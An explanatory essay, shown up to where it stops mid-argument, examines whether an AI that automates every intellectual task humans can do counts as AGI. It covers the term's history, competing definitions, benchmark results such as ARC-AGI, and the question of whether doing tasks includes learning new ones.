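# Does automating every intellectual task humans can do amount to artificial general intelligence?

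## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with the breadth of human intelligence, unlike a program that only plays chess. People who use the term disagree about what that breadth requires. One common answer is that if AI can automate every intellectual task humans can do, then it is AGI. We can call this claim "the task definition of AGI".

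Suppose an engineering consultancy rents AI from an outside supplier. The AI reads tenders, writes bids, runs structural calculations, argues with clients over invoices, keeps the books and drafts replies when planning authorities object. The staff no longer do any of this work, and it is done as well as before. Now suppose every other firm, laboratory, court and newspaper does the same, until the rented AI can do any desk work that a person can. Is anything missing that should stop us from calling this AGI?

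The owner of the consultancy would probably answer no. A psychologist might want to know whether the AI can learn a new line of work or can only do the ones it came with. The supplier might disclose that users are logging in to four thousand separate programs. Whether these details matter depends partly on what people wanted to use the term "artificial general intelligence" for.

### Where the wording comes from

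People were defining machine intelligence by the full range of human intellectual activity before the term AGI existed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That standard is well above AGI, since a machine that only matched people would not meet it.

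The word "all" carried over from Good's definition. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities also surpasses them at designing machines and can build a better successor. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at everything except engineering would not set off the explosion. Good also had a theory of how the brain works and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he kept both ideas out of the definition.

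The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers. He used the phrase for AI that roughly matches or exceeds the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person at almost any point in industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The last part of this definition is close to the task definition. The middle part adds a separate condition, that the system can acquire knowledge, and it is an open question whether doing every task already implies that.

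Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and others invented it again. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

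The term caught on because it expressed a complaint about AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that some researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, with the chess computer Deep Blue as the prime example. "General" meant "more than one thing", but the word doesn't specify how much more. Goertzel himself thought it a problematic choice because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The task definition avoids this difficulty by using the range of intellectual tasks humans can do as its standard.

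In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with what he called the employment test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson's sample from a public list of job classifications included financial examiner, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. Much of the sample is manual work, which the task definition leaves out. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

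Nilsson loosened the test by requiring only the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone goes on to do it. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that he did so partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, leaned towards Nilsson's test as its own working definition. It suggested fixing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would train itself much faster.

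The wording now in circulation is a shorter version of these. *AGI Defined*, an article about a taxonomy of AI systems from Google researchers, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Variants differ in how much they require. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the common definition covers "the vast majority" of cognitive tasks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg now separates a "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from a "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. A system could meet the minimal definition and still be far from automating every task. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports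 that the institute, an essay platform Legg co-directs, defines AGI without mentioning tasks, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

### One sentence, two directions

"AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can" has the form of a definition, so it implies both that an AGI could automate every such task and that whatever automates every such task is an AGI.

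Few people dispute the forward reading, that an artificial general intelligence could do every intellectual task humans can. An AI that could never manage bookkeeping or contract law, however long it studied, would lack some of the breadth of human intelligence, and it would be odd to call it "general". But "could" has to be read loosely, because an AI as able as one ordinary person would need time to learn many of these tasks, and perhaps more talent to compose symphonies.

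The disputed reading is the backward one, that anything able to automate every intellectual task humans can do is AGI. Even if every AGI would have this ability, something that is not AGI might have it too, just as a rhombus has four equal sides but need not be a square.

The history of AI gives some reason for caution, because engineers have automated tasks that people assumed only a general mind could do, without building one. MIRI gives several examples. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 I. J. Good wrote that a program of Grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Chess programs went on to beat the best humans without having general intelligence. MIRI adds that a 1960s researcher might well have taken a self-driving car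 for a sign of AGI, but Google built its car with what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance.

People still infer general intelligence from a single task, but the task is now language instead of chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a model that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser presents this view alongside those of researchers who think today's models do not yet deserve the "G" in AGI.

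The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing standard, a habit that Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces through chess, Go and the Turing test. If that happened with chess, the early researchers were less wrong than they look. Whether or not it did, defining general intelligence by every intellectual task has an advantage. There may be one trick for chess and another for driving, but a sceptic who relies on this explanation would now have to suppose a trick for every task at once, including the task of inventing tricks. Since the definition already includes every intellectual task, any remaining objection has to rest on something other than a task.

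MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI", which a team of researchers assembles from the best narrow programs of the day, and denied that it would be a general intelligence. This example doesn't refute the claim, because the Kludge AI is terrible at most tasks. But MIRI also argued that it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary environments, or to transfer what it had learned in one domain to another. If decades of additions made the same system excellent at every task humans can do, it might have gained both abilities along the way, because some of the tasks demand them. If it did every task without them, it would be a counterexample to the backward reading, that doing every task is enough for general intelligence. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a system is possible.

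### Equivalent in what sense?

Defenders often make the more careful claim that the system is *functionally* AGI, even if it is nothing like a human mind. "Functionally" can mean at least three things, which pocket calculators can illustrate.

Two calculators with different circuits have **equivalence of coverage** if they can do the same set of tasks, such as giving the right answer to every sum of up to twelve digits. They also have **equivalence of role** if they have the same effects when used. For example, a shopkeeper could swap one for the other and nothing would change at the till, because they cost the same, answer equally fast and break down equally rarely. A calculator the size of a wardrobe that takes an hour over each sum would have the same coverage but not the same role. Two calculators of the same model have **equivalence of organisation** because they work in the same way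 inside.

The claim is nearly true by definition if it is about coverage. An AI that automates every intellectual task humans can do covers the full range of those tasks, and may well cover more. If "the breadth of human intelligence" also means that range, calling such an AI general only repeats the description. There is still a little room to dispute whether breadth is a matter of tasks. But a claim that is nearly true by definition gives no information about what would happen once people put the system to work.

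People mostly care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on jobs, research and the balance of power, which depend on the role it plays. Those effects do not necessarily follow from automating every task, so anyone who expects them from a system that does so has to argue for the connection. Gubrud gives a grim example, though he compares machines with people. Human engineers, planners and soldiers get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, and each takes some twenty years to educate. The machines that replace them do the same tasks, but a government can copy them as fast as factories allow and order them into action "without delay or resistance", which changes the danger.

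Two AI systems with the same coverage can differ widely. One may cost a hundred times as much as the other, or act only on request while the other finds tasks on its own. Nilsson's amendment also lets coverage and effect differ, since a capability that nobody uses has full coverage and almost no effect on employment. An argument for equivalence of role therefore needs premises about price, speed, reliability and how the tasks fit together. For example, people dispute these premises when they debate Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which many task-focused systems together do everything an AGI could.

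The claim does not cover how a system is organised. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not copy the human brain, and need not be "conscious" or have any other competence their use does not require. Even Newell and his colleagues, in the passage MIRI quotes, allowed that a chess machine might be supremely effective while using methods quite different from a human's, as the wheel differs from the leg.

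AI can meet the task definition without thinking as we do, unless that internal difference has external effects. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. As a point about how the models work, this does not affect the claim. But if needing so much data meant that the models fail wherever data are scarce, some human tasks would lie outside C. And if computing costs made the AI more expensive than a person, the two would differ in role.

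### Where an objector can attack

The claim leaves the set of tasks undefined. Someone has to decide which humans set the standard, what tools and how much time they get, and whether comforting a frightened client is an intellectual task. "Automate" is also unclear, since a system that gets nine cases in ten right still needs a person to find the tenth. An objector could also argue that the list of human tasks keeps growing, so an AI might do everything on today's list without being able to learn the tasks added next year.

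A separate objection, raised in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), is that abilities demonstrated across several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. Other critics grant that a single system can do every task, but object that it has no goals of its own or that it produces the right answers without understanding them. Finally, someone has to establish that the AI covers every task, and AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. When Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a threshold that anyone could check.

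## Which tasks count, and what it means to automate one

Whether an AI can do every intellectual task humans can do depends on which humans are meant. Suppose Ana can do tasks a, b and c, Ben can do c, d and e, and Cem can do c, e and f. Working together, they can also do g, which none of them can do alone. "What humans can do" could then mean anything from one task (c, which all three can do) to all seven, which they can do as a team.

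| Reading | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can | c | 1 |
| Most can | c, e | 2 |
| One given person can (here Ana) | a, b, c | 3 |
| Someone can | a, b, c, d, e, f | 6 |
| Humans together can | a, b, c, d, e, f, g | 7 |

Whichever list we choose, we can call the tasks on it "human-manageable". A shorter list is not always easier. The "most can" list has only two tasks, but Ana would fail it because she can't do e.

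The readings also give different results in real tests. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every puzzle. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten random people from the internet tried each puzzle, and for 98.8 percent of the puzzles at least one of them succeeded. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept only puzzles that at least two testers had solved, so humans can solve 100 percent of them, but the testers solved only 66 percent of the test grids they attempted. A system that scored 80 percent would be below human level by the first figure and above it by the second.

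People disagree about which reading suits AGI. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "anything any human can do" sounds like an ordinary human standard but includes whatever Einstein could do. Almost everyone fails that standard, even though people are our best examples of general intelligence. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most people lack, and that people had those abilities in mind when they worried about AGI. The two writers want the term for different purposes. One person's list is enough to ask whether a system is as general as a person, but we need the list of six or seven to ask whether it could take over scientific research.

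The claim that anything able to do every task is AGI gets easier to defend as the list of tasks grows, but the system also gets harder to build. If the list holds only what everyone can do, the claim is plainly false, since a system that did only c would lack most of what Ana can do. A defender should therefore adopt at least the "someone can" reading, which is also the most straightforward reading of "every intellectual task humans can do".

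Going from six tasks to seven may add little. No single engineer can design an airliner, but much of what a team adds is dividing up the work and fitting the pieces together. Some individuals can do that, so it is already among the six. A jury might be an exception, if twelve jurors are useful because they are different people.

### How long, how well and with what

What people can do depends on how long they have. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, give legal opinions and do therapy, and a one-month AGI would have to found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would have to do basically everything,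 because longer projects can almost always be split into shorter ones. He also defines a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any n humans working together for time t.

It matters whether the time allowed for a task includes the learning done beforehand. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over many years. Ngo replied, about a similar case from engineering, that it is unfair to ask whatever questions one expert happens to have been studying. He thought the fair comparison was to set the month of research itself as a one-month task. This is reasonable, but it makes a good deal of learning part of the task.

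Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. Saying that a program beats "most humans" at chess means little when many of them don't know the rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested comparing AI with the median human after a month of training instead. Published definitions also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires the level of a typical human and another that requires the level of the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that "comparable to a competent human" has no fixed meaning across tasks. A competent translator is a trained professional, but nearly everyone is competent at small talk. We could compare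 AI with the people who regularly do each task, which would give a different but definite standard for each one.

Even the people who do some tasks disagree about what counts as good work. The essay *Why AGI is impossible* proposes leaving these tasks out and counting only those where professionals agree. That would make AGI easier to measure, but it would exclude much of what people find hardest, such as judging which of two research programmes is more promising. Another option is to keep disputed tasks and ask whether the AI's work holds up as well as a professional's when other professionals debate both.

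Tests of general intelligence differ in the tools they allow. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which an AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, and a judge designs several days of work for them. The foundation's newest benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games without instructions. People have to figure them out on first sight, without outside tools, in a session of about twenty minutes.

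When we decide which tasks humans can do, we can let people use ordinary software and reference works, but not AI that could do the task for them. Otherwise, the tasks would include everything a person and an AI can do together, and the AI would have to match that on its own. The standard would also rise with each better AI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition because "human" is ill-defined and nobody has specified the tasks, how to combine abilities, or the resource budget. But someone who uses the term can specify them. Two people who specify them differently may then disagree about whether a system is AGI even if they agree about everything it can do.

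### Work that needs hands, and work that needs a person

The task definition leaves out physical work because we don't think that someone who becomes paralysed loses general intelligence. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed a test in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A paralysed person would fail that test even though they still understand kitchens. So it makes sense to leave out the pouring but include knowing where people keep their coffee.

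Most jobs mix intellectual and physical tasks. A rough rule is that a task is intellectual if a person could do it through a computer, as in Ng's test. Reading an X-ray would count, but setting the bone would not. The rule gives odd results when people operate machines from a screen, as drone pilots do, so a definition would have to say whether steering counts.

Other tasks seem to need a human for reasons other than physical ability, such as testifying as a witness, consenting to one's own operation or keeping a widowed neighbour company. An AI might organise a witness's memories better than he could, but the court wants to hear from the person who was there and to have him cross-examined. It is unclear whether an AI that can't testify in his place has failed at an intellectual task.

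Consent is the clearest case. If Ben needs a knee operation, Ana normally can't consent for him, however clever she is, because he is the patient. If "consenting to Ben's operation" were an intellectual task, nearly everyone alive would fail it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Understanding the risks and weighing them against his knee pain do take intelligence, so those parts can stay on the list. We can treat testimony the same way, by counting the abilities to recall events accurately and answer hostile questions, but not the fact of having been at the scene.

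Company is less clear. An AI can provide the conversation, but the widow may want her neighbour because he is a person who chose to come. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay on the range of human work, points out that people may prefer a human therapist, or want to know that a human sang a song, even when an AI has the skill. *The case for AGI by 2030* gives priests and artists as examples. In these cases the customer wants a human to do the work, so an AI couldn't meet the request by getting better at it.

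A sensible rule is to leave a task off the list if the only reason an AI can't do it is that it isn't a particular person, or isn't a person at all. Leaving these tasks out doesn't weaken the claim about coverage, since the range of abilities is unchanged. It does matter for the claim about role, because an AI that automated every intellectual task on the list would still leave some people in paid work, and predictions of its effect on jobs have to allow for them.

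### Are humans general in the first place?

All of these readings use humans as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv say this is a mistake, because they think humans are specialists. They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, from plumbing to mathematics. They call both reasons circular, because both define generality by what humans do, which guarantees that humans count as general.

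Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed for survival. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is good compared with other people, but a modern programmer can write a program that plays far better without much difficulty. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and Carlsen is merely much less bad. There are also things we can barely do, such as finding our way by echo as bats do.

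Goldfeder and colleagues then use the "no free lunch" theorem, a 1997 result by David Wolpert and William Macready, against any definition that requires intelligence at everything. Roughly, the theorem says that if we add up how well a method does over all possible problems, the total is the same for every method. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three cases that nobody has seen. Eight rules are possible, and whatever we guess, we get an average of one and a half cases right across them, so no way of guessing beats another. A method can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and the method suits the likely ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero.

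A definition of AGI that requires a system to do anything computable therefore rules out every finite system, while one that requires it to do anything humans can do describes a system that isn't general. Goldfeder and colleagues put Demis Hassabis's definition in the second group. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

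LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he held that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that creatures who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

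Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

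They have the stronger argument about Turing machines. Almost any computer can compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and nobody calls a laptop with an empty disk generally intelligent. But the chess example supports their case less than they suggest, because Carlsen's weakness against computers is about how well he plays, not how many kinds of thing he can do. A person who is mediocre at chess, cooking and contract law still has broader abilities than a chess program. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas similarly treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

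The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't count against the task definition either. It gives equal weight to every possible problem, including countless problems with no learnable pattern. The tasks people do are a small, highly structured subset of these problems, and one system could be good at all of them while doing badly on problems nobody will ever set. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, so we should use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but a system only has to be as good as people at each task to meet the task definition.

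The remaining objection is to the word "general". If we replaced "AGI" with "AI with the breadth of human intelligence", which is how most people use it, the dilemma would disappear. LeCun seems to accept the idea and object to the term. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a talk in which he said "I hate that term" about AGI, but held that human-level machine intelligence is possible. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to surpass humans "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

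Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They answer that semantics matter when a whole field is choosing its goal, because a human yardstick could lead researchers to imitate people and neglect useful things people can't do. They would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They may be right about the goal, but it doesn't follow that a system which did everything people can do would fall short of AGI, and their own goal covers all the same tasks. Their more important disagreement with the task definition is that they would measure how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do.

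### What people do apart from tasks

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu objects to the word "task" in The Hinternet's *AGI is impossible* (2025). His first example is Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers in Uzbekistan. ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025, and he expected that to change by 2027. But there could easily be a village with a nameless dialect between Karakalpak and its neighbours, and speaking that dialect is also something humans can do. If we answer that we could quickly adapt the AI to the dialect, we could say the same about an AI that knows only English and hasn't yet learned Russian. In his view, having more speakers is no reason to count Russian as a task and leave out the dialect.

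Smith-Ruiu thinks that most language is a way of sharing feeling, and that contracts and board minutes are a late and specialised use of it. He gives the example of five-year-old twins in a car who discover that calling cows "bows" brings a wonderful expression to their mother's face, so they keep doing it. In another example, two lovers say "cleepy" for "sleepy", which means something that "I'm sleepy, and I love you" doesn't. He argues that most of what people want to do has no name and solves no problem, and that we would need a very poor idea of what people do to suppose that AI could do all of it.

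These are two separate objections, and the one about the village is the more serious problem for the task definition. On the "someone can" reading, speaking as the village does counts as a task, and so does understanding every family's private jokes. No system could know all of these from the start. In a follow-up for The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu allows that defenders of AGI must instead mean an AI that could in principle *learn* any intellectual task a human could do. Such a system wouldn't need to know Karakalpak in advance, but it would have to work out the grammar when it met the language, as a human linguist might. He asks why they don't say so if that is what they mean.

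One reader suggested instead a list based on what the market demands, such as the skills of an office worker who speaks the major languages. In the comments at The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu was appalled by this. He had a point, because an AI that did only the work people pay for might be very important, but it wouldn't do every intellectual task humans can do.

The twins are easier to answer. The task definition covers only tasks, and the twins aren't trying to get anything done that someone else could do for them. A machine that said "bow" for them would spoil the game. Smith-Ruiu admits in the follow-up that he had left the word "intellectual" out of the definition, but he still argues that people don't wish to perform intellectual tasks; they wish to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. That may well be true of many mathematicians, but another mathematician,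 or a machine, can prove the same theorem without those motives.

A scenario in his first essay counts against him. He thinks that if AI watched us everywhere, through recording devices and neural implants, it could learn the rules of every private game as soon as we do and play along. That suggests the AI lacks access to the car and the bedroom rather than some kind of intelligence. He considers the scenario dreadful because of what it would do to people's bonds with each other, which is a good reason not to build it. His argument does show that we can't conclude, as people sometimes do, that an AI that does every intellectual task does everything humans do.

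### What it takes to automate a task

"Automate" is as vague as "humans". In this claim, automating a task has to mean taking it from request to result under four conditions.

An AI automates an instance of a task only if no human does part of the work. Someone still has to request the work, and someone may use the result. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a little too strict here. A parent who hires someone to plan the children's summer still has to answer questions about swimming lessons and grandparents, and an AI may ask those questions too. It should need no more help than the client would have to give a human contractor. If an employee has to rewrite half the plan, the AI has assisted with the task without automating it.

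A system doesn't have to be perfect to automate a task, since human workers make mistakes too. The ARC-AGI-2 testers, for example, failed on a third of the test grids they attempted. A natural standard is the error rate of people who do the task for a living, but small error rates compound over many steps. If a job has a hundred steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, it finishes the whole job correctly only 37 percent of the time. If the system doesn't flag its mistakes, someone has to check every result, so every instance of the task still requires human work.

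**Cost.** Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 solved 88 percent of a set of first-version ARC puzzles at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. People need about thirty seconds for such a puzzle, so nobody would have replaced a person with that system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the newer set of 55 video games for $26,000, or about $470 a game. At the basic rate ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers, twenty minutes of a person's time costs around $30, though not every person would win.

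Prices like these matter much more for equivalence of role than for equivalence of coverage. Ngo expects cost to be a minor obstacle, because an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. But that share can still cost more than employing a bookkeeper.

**Who did the engineering.** To show that its public games prove nothing, *ARC-AGI-3* presents a program that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying moves that humans made. The program needs no human work when it runs, never fails and costs almost nothing, so it meets the other three conditions. But all the intelligence came from the people whose moves it copies.

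Real cases are harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a "harness" is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The foundation had researchers write harnesses with a few of the games in mind, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one. On another game it scored 0.0 percent both ways. The strategy that people had put into the harness suited the first game but not the second, where the model couldn't find a strategy of its own.

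GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on the software used to run it. It scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent, for $19,000, with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. Humans wrote that software too, but it contains nothing about the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about an earlier model, argues that these settings match the way its models work in its ordinary products, which is a good defence. The useful test is whether the same engineering would help with a task the engineers had never thought of, as better memory would but a list of winning moves would not.

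### A machine for each task, or a system that does them on request

People easily confuse the claim that, for each task, someone could build a machine that does it with the claim that a system exists that does each task on request. The condition about engineering separates the two.

Suppose a client asks the engineering consultancy how a new kind of timber joint behaves in a fire, and no program can answer. The AI supplier puts a team on it. They read the literature, burn some joints, collect the data and train a model. Six weeks later, the model answers the consultancy's question in two seconds. From then on, questions about timber joints need no human work. If the supplier can do this for any question a client might ask, the first statement is true. But people still have to work out how to answer each new kind of question, so any general intelligence in this arrangement belongs to the supplier's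 engineers.

*ARC-AGI-3* described the reasoning models of early 2026 in similar terms. They could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers, but collecting the knowledge and building the checks was expensive, so the next fields to be automated would be those where investors saw a return. The models were still "bottlenecked by human intelligence" and scored below 1 percent on the new games. By September, GPT-6 Astra could play unfamiliar games without anyone building a machine for each one. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into logical rules, invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, and needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

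Requiring that humans had no part in making the system would be too strict, because all AI has human builders, just as people have parents and teachers. We don't credit a surgeon's operations to her old anatomy professor, since she can operate on a patient with an unusual artery without his help. Similarly, it doesn't matter how much human work went into the AI before a request, provided that nobody has to do more engineering when the request is new.

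The supplier can't meet this condition just by finishing a very long list of programs, because clients will keep asking for things that aren't on it. But the engineers who build the timber model are also doing intellectual work, so an AI that does every intellectual task humans can do would do theirs too.

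## Whether automating every task includes learning new ones

A system could do every task on a list and still be unable to handle a new one. Suppose the AI supplier completes its collection of forty million programs, one for every kind of desk work anyone has thought of, and each does its job as well as a professional. The supplier's engineers then retire. When a client asks for something that none of the programs can do, the client gets an error message. It would be odd to call this collection artificial general intelligence, since even a mediocre junior office worker would have attempted the task.

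Boris Kriuk argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that very large collections of narrow abilities can come close to meeting the task definition and still miss whatever people wanted it to capture. He considers a system narrow, however many things it can do, if a human has to change it whenever new circumstances call for new behaviour. By that standard, forty million programs are as narrow as one, because the engineers did all the adapting.

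The objection separates competence, the ability to do a task now, from learning, the process of becoming able to do a new one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that we use "intelligent" for both, as when we call a child intelligent because of how she learns and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. In people the two nearly always come together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a program, freeze it and release a copy that can work for years without learning anything. The copy can also gain a skill by download, without any study.

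Skill is weaker evidence of learning ability in a machine than in a person. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, explains this with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a woman who plays it well must be good at learning, and she could probably have learned other things instead. We can't infer this about a chess program because, as Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can give a program as much skill as they like, either by building in what they know about the task or by training it on unlimited data.

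### The new-task argument

Defenders of the task definition can reply that learning is one of the things people do at their desks:

1. The system automates every human-manageable task.
2. Working out how to do an unfamiliar task, and setting up a way of doing it, is a human-manageable task.
3. So the system automates working out how to do unfamiliar tasks and setting up ways of doing them.
4. So if a task comes up that the system can't yet do but people could learn to do, the system can extend its own range to include it.

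We can call this the new-task argument. It comes mainly from Drexler, who says that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that this ability is itself a capability. With people, we distinguish learning to program, which changes the person, from programming a machine, which changes the machine. Drexler thinks this distinction is artificial for computers. In his view, developing a capability means building something that has it, and the builder need not change.

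Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a shorter version of the argument in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah 2019). He considers AI "services", each of which does one kind of task. Almost everything we do can be thought of as a task, including creating a new service. When a new task comes up, a service for creating services can train a new system to do it or combine existing ones. Shah concludes that the collection as a whole is generally intelligent, even if there is always some task that no existing service does.

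None of the forty million programs can do the engineers' job of adding another, so they are not a counterexample to the task definition. Chollet unintentionally supports this reply when he argues that being good at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. People can do that meta-task, so a full list of what they can do includes it.

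The question is whether a system that automates every task humans can do would be AGI, so we assume that such a system exists. An objector can still doubt that anyone will ever build one, but that doubt doesn't affect the answer. A more promising objection is to question how much we can include in "working out how to do an unfamiliar task".

### A tax return nobody has filed before

Suppose a government decides to tax empty desks. Every firm must report how many of its desks stood unused on an average working day, and pay tax on any beyond 10% of its total. Nobody has ever filed such a return, and the engineering consultancy has to file one by June.

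An AI with a fixed list of skills has programs for payroll tax and property tax, but not for a new tax on desks. It reports that it can't help if its makers were careful; otherwise it uses the most similar program and wrongly returns a property tax form, with the floor area entered in the box for desks. Either way, someone at the supplier has to read the new law and write a new program, and do so again when the government taxes something else the following year.

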